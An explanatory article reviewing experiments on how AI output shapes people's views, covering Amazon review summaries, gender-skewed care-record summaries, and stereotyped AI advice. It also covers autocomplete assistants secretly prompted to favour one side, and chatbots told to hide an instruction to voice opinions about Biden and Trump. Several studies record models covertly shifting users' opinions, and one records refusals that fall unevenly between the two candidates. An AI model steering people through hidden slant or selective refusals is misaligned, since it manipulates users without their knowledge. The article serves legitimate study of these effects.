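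Amazon shows its AI summary above the customer reviews. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026), a preregistered experiment, tested whether that order matters. The 278 American participants imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product they first saw the seller's description, then either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. After each step they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, both on five-point scales.

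The summaries and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted. To get two versions of a summary, the researchers took Amazon's real one and reversed its judgements by hand, for instance changing a fast autofocus to a slow one. The reviews were real, with four or five stars in the positive sets and one or two in the negative sets. The summaries' slant was therefore deliberate, like prompted bias, and stronger than in most real summaries, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

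They measured how far each source moved a rating in its own direction:

influence = (rating after − rating before) × (+1 for a positive source, −1 for a negative one)

A drop of one point after a negative summary therefore counts as +1. On average, the summaries moved people's feelings about a product by 0.64 points and their intention to buy by 0.61. The fitted model for feelings implies the following shifts for someone whose previous rating was average:

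| AI summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |

A summary was roughly twice as influential when it came first, and negative summaries had much more effect than positive ones. The second difference may come partly from the rating scale. If the seller's description had already made a good impression, the rating had more room to fall than to rise.

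The customer reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. When the two conflicted, the reviews changed people's feelings about the product in more than three quarters of cases, and the summary in just over half. Someone who reads the reviews after a misleading summary can therefore correct much of the first impression. Everyone in the experiment had to read the reviews, but a shopper can stop at the summary.

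Participants ranked the reviews as the most helpful source, well ahead of the AI summary, and several wrote that they trusted people more than AI. But in about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved their rating more. The reverse happened in about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs confirmation. If the result holds, telling people to be sceptical of AI summaries may achieve little, because these readers were already sceptical and the summaries still influenced them. The researchers suggest showing the summary after some of the reviews, or flagging a summary that disagrees with the reviews.

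### Care records that differ only in gender

A summary of a person can leave something out because of who the person is. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, looked for this in the records of older people receiving care from a London local authority, in which social workers had briefly described each person's needs. Care services in Britain and the United States have begun to use language models to condense such notes, partly because nobody has time to read records that may go back decades.

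The study uses a standard called counterfactual fairness. A model meets it if its output would have been the same had the person's gender been different and everything else equal:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | a, x) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | a, x), for every possible output y

Ŷ is the model's output, a is the person's actual gender, a′ is the other gender, and x is everything else in the record. The two sides of the equation are the probabilities of the same output for the real person and for an imagined version of that person with the other gender.

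Rickman had Llama 3 rewrite each portrait with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith", who could not get around her flat unaided, became "Mr Smith" with the same difficulty. He left out cases that would not be comparable after the change, such as those involving domestic violence or a mastectomy, and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, which left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

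Because two summaries rarely match word for word, Rickman compared their tone, their themes and the words they used. He considered three automatic tools for scoring tone but dropped one because it gave different scores to original texts that differed only in the person's gender.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women on any measure. Google's Gemma, released the same year, showed the largest differences, greater than those in two models from 2019. Its summaries of men mentioned physical and mental health problems more often and described them more directly, while its summaries of women more often played down their needs. The commentary *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an example in which the man's summary kept objective language about cognitive decline and the risk of fractures, while the woman's recast the same facts as emotional sensitivity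 and anxiety.

Gemma's summaries of men were also more negative in tone. Social workers allocate care according to need, so a bleaker account may bring a person more help, and the milder account of a woman's health could lead to her receiving fewer services. A tone score alone would suggest bias against men, but it is impossible to tell who is worse off without knowing how readers will use the text.

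Rickman measured only the text of the summaries. No social worker in the study made a decision based on them, so any effect on care is an inference from how the system works. The results also apply only to small versions of two models from 2024, and later versions could behave differently. The contrast between the two is still useful to buyers of such tools, because it shows that a model can summarise these records without treating men and women differently.

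Gender differences also appear in many other kinds of generated text. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 16 studies of gender bias, about 94% of which found it. The true share could be lower, because studies that find no bias may be harder to publish. In one of the studies, GPT-3.5 wrote recommendation letters that more often described men as assertive and accomplished, and women as warm and cooperative. Wang and colleagues cite another study, which found gender stereotypes and assumptions in a set of 10,000 AI-generated product descriptions that sellers had posted on eBay.

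### Stereotyped descriptions and readers' judgements

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 782 participants, that tested whether such descriptions affect how readers see people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers, all young white men and women, and chose the character traits that best fitted their first impression. People in an earlier study had rated each of the 48 traits on a five-point scale from strongly associated with women to strongly associated with men. A participant's bias was the difference between the average score of the traits they chose for men and the average for women.

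Each participant judged 24 faces alone and then 24 new faces with advice that supposedly came from an AI. In the first two experiments, the advice highlighted two of the six available traits. The researchers chose these traits so that the advice always fitted gender stereotypes for one group and always contradicted them for another.

In every group, participants made stereotyped choices before they received advice. Stereotyped advice made their choices more stereotyped, while advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the pattern, leading people to choose more "male" traits for women than for men. To measure how much of the advice's bias carried over to participants, Allan and colleagues divided the participants' bias by the bias in the advice. In the second experiment, which repeated the first with about twice as many people per group, this ratio was 0.46 for advice that matched the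 stereotypes and 0.29 for advice that contradicted them.

The researchers take this as a sign that stereotyped advice spreads more easily. But part of the gap comes from how they calculated it. Participants who got stereotyped advice already leaned toward it, while the other group first had to overcome their own lean. The two figures would therefore differ even if both kinds of advice had moved people equally far.

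The third and fourth experiments replaced the highlighted traits with descriptions of about 30 words written by GPT-3.5, the model family behind early ChatGPT. The researchers gave the model three traits for each description and told it not to use gendered pronouns, so that any description could go with any face. The descriptions strengthened or reversed participants' stereotypes much as the single traits had. In the third experiment, which had GPT-3.5 use the given traits word for word as far as possible, the share that carried over to participants' judgments was 0.51 for stereotyped descriptions and 0.45 for the opposite kind, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explaining the advice in sentences seems to have made it more convincing only when it went against a stereotype.

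Another group read descriptions built from neutral traits. In the third experiment, these descriptions removed participants' bias almost entirely. In the fourth, where GPT-3.5 could reword the traits, participants remained as biased as before. A neutral description may therefore not be enough to counter a stereotype the reader already holds.

These effects are far larger than those in the history experiment. In the second experiment, the two groups' choices differed by a Cohen's d of 2.59, compared with 0.14 for the default history summaries, though the two figures measure different things. Allan and colleagues asked people to judge strangers from a photograph, with almost no other information, and the answers they could pick included the traits in the advice. All the advice within each group also leaned the same way. The default output that Rickman studied was less uniform, and social workers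 usually know more about a client than what the client looks like.

The experiments ended with the assisted task, so they don't show whether participants went back to their earlier choices once the advice stopped. None of these studies showed readers the stereotyped text that a model produces by default. A direct test would give social workers Gemma's summaries of the same person described as a man and as a woman, and compare the care they recommend.

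## Writing assistants that suggest one side's arguments

Email programs, phone keyboards and word processors now offer to finish people's sentences. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026) cites a survey in which 44% of Americans reported using predictive text at least somewhat often. A suggested argument for one side can influence writers, who often see it while still working out what to say. If they keep it, it can also influence readers, who take it as the writer's own opinion.

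Earlier studies had found that people write more positive reviews when their writing assistant favours positive phrases. Jakesch and colleagues asked whether an assistant that favours one side of a public issue similarly changes what people write about it, and whether their opinions shift to match.

### An assistant with a view on social media

In the experiment, 1,506 Americans wrote at least five sentences on a mock-up of Reddit in reply to a question about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided, 508 had an assistant set to argue that social media is good, and 491 had one set to argue that it is bad. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. About a second and a half after a participant stopped typing, a continuation of at least a sentence or two appeared in grey, letter by letter. Participants could accept it one word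 at a time by pressing the tab key.

The researchers needed two hidden instructions to keep the assistant on one side. They placed the first before the participant's text, asking the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. This alone did not work well enough, because the model still supported the opposite view when participants argued firmly for it. The researchers then added a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, asking again for the assigned side. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported that side and 8% were balanced. When the model completed a sentence the participant had begun, 62% of its suggestions supported the assigned side.

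A separate group of 500 people labelled the opinion in each sentence of the finished posts. Unaided writers called social media good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. The favourable assistant multiplied the odds of a "good" sentence by 2.04, which would raise the share from 28% to about 44%. The critical assistant doubled the odds of a "bad" sentence.

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help, wrote 25% jointly with the model, and accepted 11.5% entirely as suggested. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions, while one in ten used the model for more than three quarters of their post. Haste explains some of the effect, since posts written in under 160 seconds reflected the assistant's slant most. But posts that took four to six minutes still differed from the control group's, with an effect size (d) of 0.34, compared with 0.5 for all posts.

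In a later survey of the participants' own views, 35% of the control group said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of the group with the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by a d of 0.22 and the critical one by 0.19, less than half the effect on the writing. The two assistants shifted opinions in opposite directions, so having help with writing can't by itself explain the changes.

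Most participants did not notice the slant. Among those who already agreed with the assistant's suggested position, 10% said that the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed, 30% said so, and more than half called the suggestions balanced. Only about 20% of those who disagreed thought that the assistant had affected their argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed.

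These comparisons rely on participants recalling, after the task, the opinion they held before it. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask beforehand so that nobody would feel committed to an answer. But the recollections also differed between the groups, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some participants may have misremembered their earlier opinion as closer to their current one, which would make it harder for them to notice any change.

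### Standardised tests, the death penalty and three other issues

One mild question about social media is a narrow basis for general claims about opinion. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues therefore ran two preregistered experiments on five other issues, with 2,582 people in all. *Science Advances* published their paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, in March 2026.

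In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, and another had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before starting. Afterwards everyone rated several issues, most of them unrelated to the essay, so that the question on testing would not stand out.

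On a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), people who had written with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. If the standard deviation was about 1.2 points, which would be ordinary for such a scale, the shift corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.4, roughly twice the effect in the social media experiment. The assistant also influenced people more than the list did. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their attitudes shifted too.

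That last result is stronger than it may look, because selection bias probably worked against it. People who accepted no suggestions were a self-selected group, so random assignment doesn't ensure that they were comparable to the whole control group. But the social media experiment found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them, so those who rejected every argument for testing were probably more sceptical of it than average to begin with. That should have made them look further from the assistant's position.

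The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four issues: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant asked whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that it should be, because the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

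This time the researchers asked participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could measure how far each person's views moved without relying on memory. Those with the assistant shifted toward the side its suggestions favored, and the control group did not. As in the older study, most participants noticed nothing wrong. Science News reports that about three quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

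### Warnings that did not help

Since people had failed to notice the bias, Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected pointing it out to protect them. Similar notices have had some success against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others immediately after it. Neither measure detectably reduced the shift.

The failure of the later notice is more surprising, because a person who has just learned that the assistant was biased could correct for it by giving a different answer in the survey. Perhaps participants did not know how much to correct, since they could not tell from the notice which of their thoughts came from the assistant. Or perhaps they saw no need to, because most of them believed that the assistant had not influenced them.

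The researchers could still have missed small benefits from the warning or debriefing. If they divided the 1,097 people evenly into control, unwarned, warned and debriefed groups, each had about 274 members, and a simple comparison of two groups has a margin of error of about 0.17 standard deviations. Measuring opinions beforehand would narrow that somewhat. The result rules out the possibility that the warning removed most of the effect, but it may not rule out a reduction of a fifth.

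The wording of the notice probably also matters. Naaman says that participants were told the AI would be, or had been, biased. Science News compares this to the standard small print saying that a chatbot can make mistakes, which prompts people to check facts. A one-sided list of true arguments would pass such a check. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning might have to appear alongside the biased suggestion to work, but the team has not yet tested this. Notices that only label a text as AI-generated are a different measure.

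### Why writing might change the writer's mind

Jakesch and colleagues consider three explanations. The simplest is that the assistant gives the writer new information, such as a benefit or harm the writer had not thought of, and the writer finds it convincing. If arguments persuaded people one by one, the posts should have drifted further toward the assistant's side as they went on. But the groups' posts already differed in the first sentence, and the gap stayed about the same. The list of arguments in the later study tests this explanation more directly. People who read the AI's arguments without co-writing changed their opinions less than people who wrote with the assistant.

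The comparison with the list is imperfect because people see a list once, before they start writing, and can skim it, while an assistant repeatedly suggests arguments that fit the sentence they are writing. Some of the assistant's extra influence could therefore come from repetition and timing rather than from the act of writing.

The second explanation is social pressure, since people may treat the assistant as a knowledgeable partner whose approval matters. Participants did think highly of it, with 84% of those who shared its view crediting it with expertise and only 15% of those who disagreed with it saying it lacked expertise. However, the researchers had presented it as a tool without a name or personality, and participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to agree with it. They may have found its arguments more convincing because they respected its knowledge, without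 wanting to please it.

The third explanation is self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972. It holds that people who lack a firm opinion work out what they think partly by observing what they do. Someone who has just written three sentences praising social media, prompted by an assistant's suggestions, may conclude that they like it. As the theory predicts, opinions moved more among people who accepted many suggestions, but this is weak evidence because those people also tended to agree with the assistant from the start.

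Williams-Ceci mentions two similar explanations. In cognitive dissonance, people notice a mismatch between what they wrote and what they believe, and adjust the belief to remove the discomfort. In biased scanning, writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and they are still the easiest to recall when people give their opinion in the survey. The experiments can't distinguish between all three explanations, and the team did not design them to.

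The results for people who accepted no suggestions are the hardest to explain by self-perception or dissonance, at least if only accepted words count. These people wrote every word themselves, so they had no borrowed opinion to explain or justify. Biased scanning explains the results more easily, since reading a suggestion is enough to bring an argument to mind. Self-perception could still apply if the suggestions also changed what people wrote in their own words, and keystroke records from the social media experiment suggest that they did.

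### From having ideas to judging them

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues gave 19 people the same task with a similar assistant and interviewed them straight afterwards. The interviewer played back a recording of each session, pausing at each suggestion to ask what the person had been thinking. The researchers also analysed the logs of 1,291 of the original 1,506 participants, so this analysis explains the earlier result in more detail but does not independently replicate it.

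The researchers drew a sequence of three steps from the interviews. First, the suggestion captures the writer's attention. Writers usually pause to think of what comes next, and the assistant offered a suggestion at every pause. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. Another, a trained writer, typed as fast as possible to keep suggestions from appearing.

The writer then decides whether to include the suggestion, usually based on whether they agree with it. Some people applied this test loosely, accepting sentences that merely did not contradict their views or that they admired for their polish. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong". Two said that after several good suggestions they began pressing tab to accept new ones without reading to the end.

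In the last step, writers made the idea personal by trimming the sentence, changing a word or adding an example from their own lives. These edits usually didn't change the main idea. Even people who rejected a suggestion often wrote a reply to it, so the suggestion still determined their topic.

Writers felt in charge because they could refuse or delete any suggestion, but they were choosing from a selection they had not made themselves. Bhat and colleagues compare this with agenda-setting, the theory that newspapers have more influence over which issues people think about than over their opinions on those issues.

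The logs can be used to estimate how long participants spent judging suggestions. On average, participants took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Members of the control group also paused while writing, and the researchers calculated that suggestions would have been on their screens for 72 seconds. Participants with the assistant probably spent the extra 37 to 42 seconds reading and weighing its text.

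The team sorted suggestions and essay sentences into 20 topics, such as loneliness or access to news. If a participant saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times higher. The odds that it appeared in text they typed themselves were 1.65 times higher. Addiction and distraction, for instance, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions, 14.5% of the essays written with that assistant, and 7.5% of the text that participants typed themselves in those essays.

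The assistant continued whatever the participant had begun, so a writer who brought up bullying would then see suggestions about bullying. This strengthens the link between suggestions and essay topics even if the suggestions had no influence. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. Essays written with the critical assistant focused more on addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group's did, and those written with the favourable assistant focused more on friendship and global connections. The AI-assisted essays also covered a narrower range of subjects.

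Bhat and colleagues suggest that assistants should finish sentences only when the writer's direction is clear, and should present new ideas in a sidebar or several at a time. Naaman, who worked on all three studies, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. Nobody in these experiments tried either approach, so how they would affect opinions is unknown.

### Predictive text and gender stereotypes

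Phone keyboards usually suggest single words, which can rarely make an argument but can still imply an assumption. After "the doctor said that", for example, a keyboard may offer "he" or "she". In a study first released in 2024, Baumler and Daumé tested whether such suggestions change the stories people write. They also tested whether suggestions that go against a stereotype influence writers as much as those that match it, which matters to developers who hope to correct human bias by correcting the model.

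The analysis covers 414 people, who each continued seven short stories on a phone. Seventy-four wrote unaided, and the other 340 saw up to three suggested words at a time from a small version of Meta's Llama 2. For each story, the researchers prompted the model to make a character either fit or contradict a stereotype. A larger model then labelled the characters in the finished stories, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

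The table gives the ratio of stories in which the character had the stereotypical gender to stories in which the character had the opposite one. For the two weddings, the stereotypical choice is a spouse of the other sex.

| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions that fit the stereotype | Suggestions against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
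| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Joe's spouse | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Sherry's spouse | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Suggestions that fitted the stereotype made no significant difference. People writing alone already made nearly all presidents and detectives men, so the suggestions could change little. Even the jump from 14.7 to 34.3 for presidents is based on only a few stories about women. Suggestions against the stereotype changed the stories, significantly in every case except Joe's wedding, but never made the unexpected gender more common than the expected one.

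Participants were less likely to accept a suggested word that would make the detective a woman than one that would make the detective a man (d = 0.48), and the same was true of the president (d = 0.44). They also accepted only part of some suggestions. When the model proposed a threatening woman as president, participants wrote more women presidents but made them benevolent.

Suggestions against the stereotype thus changed the stories more, even though writers resisted them more. The larger effect depends on the starting point, since a stereotype that already dominates can hardly grow. Because of the resistance, a balanced model would not produce balanced stories. About 26% of American detectives are women. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a model made 26% of its detectives women, about 18% of the detectives in the resulting stories would be women. To reach 26%, the model would have to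 suggest women about half the time. Both estimates assume that the effect grows in a straight line between the two extremes they tested.

In the photograph experiments of the previous section, advice against gender stereotypes entirely reversed people's choices. Those participants picked from six traits, with the advised ones highlighted, whereas these writers could type whatever they liked. Baumler and Daumé also measured only what people wrote, so someone who accepted "she" for a doctor in a story may still think about doctors the same way.

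The University of Chicago paper *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which 672 people used an AI writing assistant while evaluating job candidates. When the suggestions described a woman called Jennifer as having stereotypically male traits, participants rated her as more competent, chose her as leader more often and offered her a higher salary, but were less willing to work with her.

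### How far this applies to ordinary assistants

The main objection to these studies is that their assistants took sides because researchers told them to. The studies show what a biased assistant can do, but a company's autocomplete has no hidden instruction to criticise social media. Jakesch and colleagues' difficulty in steering GPT-3 supports the objection. Given a single instruction to take one side, the model still agreed with writers who argued firmly for the other. An assistant with no such instruction would presumably agree with its users even more readily, and so reinforce their existing views instead of pushing everyone in one direction.

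Jakesch and colleagues accept that most real assistants will favor one side less clearly than theirs did. They chose a strong bias to find out whether the effect exists. They also argue that a single session could understate the influence of a weak bias, because people use the same assistant for months and others read what they write with it. Bhat and colleagues add that any assistant has to choose which arguments or examples to offer, and that people read and judge suggestions in the same way whether or not the bias is deliberate. But they say their conclusions about persuasion apply most strongly to assistants that clearly favor one side.

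The social media experiment allows a rough estimate of how much a less slanted assistant would move opinions. In that experiment, 86% of the full suggestions supported the assigned side and at most 6% opposed it, a gap of at least 80 percentage points, and opinions moved by a d of about 0.2. If an ordinary assistant favoured one side by 60% to 40%, a gap of 20 points, and influence were proportional to the gap, opinions would move by a d of about 0.05. An experiment would need more than 6,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably. But influence may not be proportional, because writers might ignore a weak slant altogether or notice it even less than a strong one.

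In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate, using biographies identical except for name and gender. Some students wrote unaided, some consulted a neutral chatbot, and some consulted a chatbot instructed to think in gender stereotypes. A program then calculated the share of sentences in each essay that described the graduate as independent, driven or successful. Among unaided students, this share was 12 percentage points higher in essays about men than in essays about women. The gap was 24 points among students who used the stereotyping chatbot, almost entirely because their essays about women contained fewer such sentences. It was 3 points among those who used the neutral chatbot, too small to distinguish from chance.

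This suggests that an assistant passes on bias only if it has some, and that a fair one might even reduce the writer's own. But the "neutral" chatbot was also steered, with instructions to consider only the graduate's experience and skills and to avoid gender stereotypes, so the study doesn't show what a chatbot without instructions would have done. The sizes of the gaps are also imprecise, because there were only about 20 essays for each combination of assistant and gender.

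There is less evidence on models that nobody told to take a side. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI suggestions homogenize writing toward western styles and diminish cultural nuances*, had 118 people from India and the United States write about subjects from their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western styles of writing. The bias here was the model's general preference for Western norms, which is much closer to unintended bias than the bias of a model instructed to oppose the death penalty. However, the study measured effects on style and content, not on opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that ordinary AI editing can also shift a text's stance, based on posts that models were asked to improve.

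Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether talking to a chatbot changes writers' own values. They asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as a conflict between a career and a relationship. Before writing, some discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any values. A control group read a fixed set of considerations produced by the same three models. The people who had chatted then gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than the control group did on a standard values questionnaire. The effect sizes ranged from 0.37 to 0.51, and the increase was mainly in values about getting ahead.

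An assistant can therefore shift what people care about without being instructed to, and by more than the biased autocomplete shifted opinions about social media. This doesn't prove that the chatbots' text was slanted, because the control group also read AI-written considerations. Something about the conversation itself may have caused the difference, such as having one's own concerns taken up and developed. The participants' advice also did not become more alike. And people choose to talk to a chatbot, whereas autocomplete suggestions appear mid-sentence without being requested.

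The autocomplete experiments all used models from 2023 or earlier. Newer models may have different biases, and they often write whole drafts instead of finishing phrases. Baumler and Daumé cite research in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced opinions more than shorter ones. A writer who starts from a complete draft also has less of their own text to compare it with.

### Pleasing the researchers, and what lasts

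Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly, but there is some evidence against this. When Jakesch and colleagues asked them what they thought the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Most didn't think the assistant was slanted, so they are unlikely to have agreed with it on purpose. The later experiments hid the key question among unrelated ones, and the second took its first measurement weeks in advance. Participants who learned of the bias before answering had a good reason to resist it, but their answers still shifted.

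Participants' wish to be consistent is harder to rule out. Someone who has just written in favour of standardised testing may feel awkward about opposing it on the next page, whatever they privately believe. Even with no desire to please the researchers, they could give the same survey answers as someone who had changed their mind. The awkwardness should fade once they forget the essay, so asking again a few weeks later would help to distinguish it from a real change of mind.

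These experiments did not measure participants' views again later. Jakesch and colleagues, discussing the ethics of their study, call the shift "likely transient" and no greater than the effects of ordinary advertising, although they warn elsewhere in the paper that regular use could make it larger. Dolan notes that it is unclear whether the shift in the later experiments lasts for weeks or months, or builds up with repetition. Rahman and colleagues found that the change in values had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI. They also cite a study by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot prompted to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

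If a writing assistant shifts people's opinions only briefly, using it every day might renew the shift before it fades. People might also learn to ignore its grey suggestions, as some of the interviewed writers were trying to do after a few minutes. To find out, researchers would have to give people differently biased assistants for their ordinary email and documents over several months, and survey their opinions at times when they had not just been writing.

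## Chatbot conversations about candidates and policies

In a conversation, people can question or contradict a chatbot, and its next answer depends on what they say. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such conversations change voters' preferences when nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them. Its data predate Joe Biden's withdrawal from the US presidential race in July 2024, so the results describe older models and a matchup that never went to a vote.

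### How 18 models treated Biden and Trump

The team first had 18 models vote in a simulated election between Biden and Donald Trump, 100 times each. Sixteen models chose Biden every time. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 chose him 74 times, and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford, chose him 84 times. However, a forced vote is weak evidence of how a model answers ordinary questions. Several models often refused to vote until the researchers set the election in "a virtual world".

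The researchers therefore also asked about each candidate's policies on 45 topics, such as abortion and trade. For each topic they asked what the policies were, what good they did and what harm they did. They asked every model all 270 questions ten times, which produced 48,600 answers.

| Question | Refusals, Biden | Refusals, Trump | Average length, Biden | Average length, Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
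| Positive effects of the policies | 15.8% | 21.0% | 170 words | 147 words |
| Negative effects of the policies | 35.6% | 16.9% | 144 words | 165 words |

The answers about Biden's policies were also more positive in tone, but this is weaker evidence of bias, because an accurate description of deportations needs more negative words than one of a path to citizenship. The gap in refusals is harder to explain by the candidates' records, because any president's policies have critics whose views a model can report.

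The lean was weaker in models without post-training. The chat version of Mixtral, a French model, voted for Biden 100 times out of 100, while the version without post-training split 47 to 53. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in three model families tested on survey questions about policy. The versions without post-training were mostly near the political centre, and the chat versions were close to Americans who call themselves strong Democrats. These comparisons suggest that post-training adds much of the lean, although Ceron and colleagues had linked models' stances to pretraining text.

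### Five exchanges with a voter

For the experiment, Potter and colleagues recruited 935 registered voters. Of these, 695 talked to Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, while a control group of 240 wrote down their own thoughts on the candidates' policies. The chatbot users first explained their preference to the chatbot, then had five exchanges with it, mostly about policy. Before and after these tasks, everyone divided 100 points between Biden and Trump to show how far they leaned toward each.

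The system prompt told the model to lead a comparison of Biden and Trump, to include its "own subjective thoughts" in every response, and to keep this instruction hidden. It did not mention persuasion or assign a side. The conversations therefore fall somewhere between default output and prompted bias. The lean toward Biden came from the models, but the researchers required them to express opinions, which a chatbot might not do when asked a neutral question.

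After the conversations, the average score for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. It rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among undecided voters, and stayed at 93.1 among Biden supporters. Compared with the control group, the chatbots raised the score by 1.5 (Llama) to 2.3 points (GPT-4).

About four in five participants did not change their scores, so these small averages come from a minority who moved a lot. Among the 312 Trump supporters, 58 moved toward Biden, by an average of 16.4 points, and 15 moved further toward Trump, by an average of 10.4.

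The paper's best-known figure is the change in Biden's lead, from 0.7% to 4.6%. The researchers counted anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as a vote for that candidate. Biden had 317 votes to Trump's 312 before the conversations and 333 to 301 afterwards. Only 36 people changed category, and 16 of them went from undecided to Biden. The result is fairly similar when everyone between 40 and 60 points is counted as undecided, with the lead growing from 0.3% to 3.7%. But these figures compare the same people before and after, without subtracting any change in the control group, so the 1.5 to 2.3 points are the better measure of the chatbots' effect.

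A stronger slant did not always have a stronger effect. Undecided voters moved further when the chatbot's answers favoured Biden more, but some Trump supporters reacted against an obvious slant. "Your AI sounded like a democrat," one wrote. GPT-4 favoured Biden least of the three models and had the largest estimated effect, although the differences between the models' effects are small enough to be due to chance.

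### Chatbots given a side

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used prompts to bias GPT-3.5, adding hidden text to participants' messages so that it answered as a liberal or a conservative. They kept a third version neutral. As a check, they gave all three versions a political quiz. The neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none.

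The 299 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, each used one version for two tasks. In the first, they rated their opinions of two obscure subjects on a seven-point scale before and after learning about them. One was usually popular with conservatives, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the other with liberals, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife protection law.

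In a study by Fisher and colleagues, people moved toward the chatbot's side even when it was the opposite of their own. On subjects popular with conservatives, the conservative version multiplied Democrats' odds of a more conservative shift by about 2.7 compared with the neutral version (logistic model coefficient 0.98). The liberal version cut those odds by more than half among Republicans (coefficient −0.79).

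On subjects popular with liberals, the conservative version multiplied the odds by about four in both parties, but the liberal version had no detectable effect. The neutral version had already moved both parties toward the liberal position, so there was little room for the liberal version to move them further. GPT-3.5 may have had a slant on these subjects, or people may have liked the Lacey Act once they knew what it was.

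In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They drafted a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and made a final decision. Republicans who used the liberal version of the chatbot moved 5.0 percentage points of the budget into education and 3.4 into welfare, and took 6.6 from public safety. Democrats who used the conservative version added 5.5 points for veterans and 3.0 for public safety, and cut education by 5.7.

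The three versions used similar persuasion techniques in these budget discussions, such as appeals to values and authority, but their framing differed. The conservative version emphasised security and public safety, while the liberal one put more weight on fairness and equality.

Fisher and colleagues also asked participants whether they knew more about AI than most people, and suggest that education about AI could reduce the influence of bias, but their evidence for this is weak. Self-reported knowledge was clearly associated with a difference only among Democrats on topics popular with conservatives, with weaker signs in two of the budget results. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign knowledge at random. They also describe adding self-reported knowledge to their model as a control variable, which would show whether knowledgeable people shifted differently overall,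 but not whether the chatbot's bias affected them less.

About 54% of participants given a biased version recognised the bias, and they were swayed about as much as those who did not. Those who recognised it did so unaided, whereas other experiments have tested the effect of telling people about a bias.

### Arguing a side or behaving naturally

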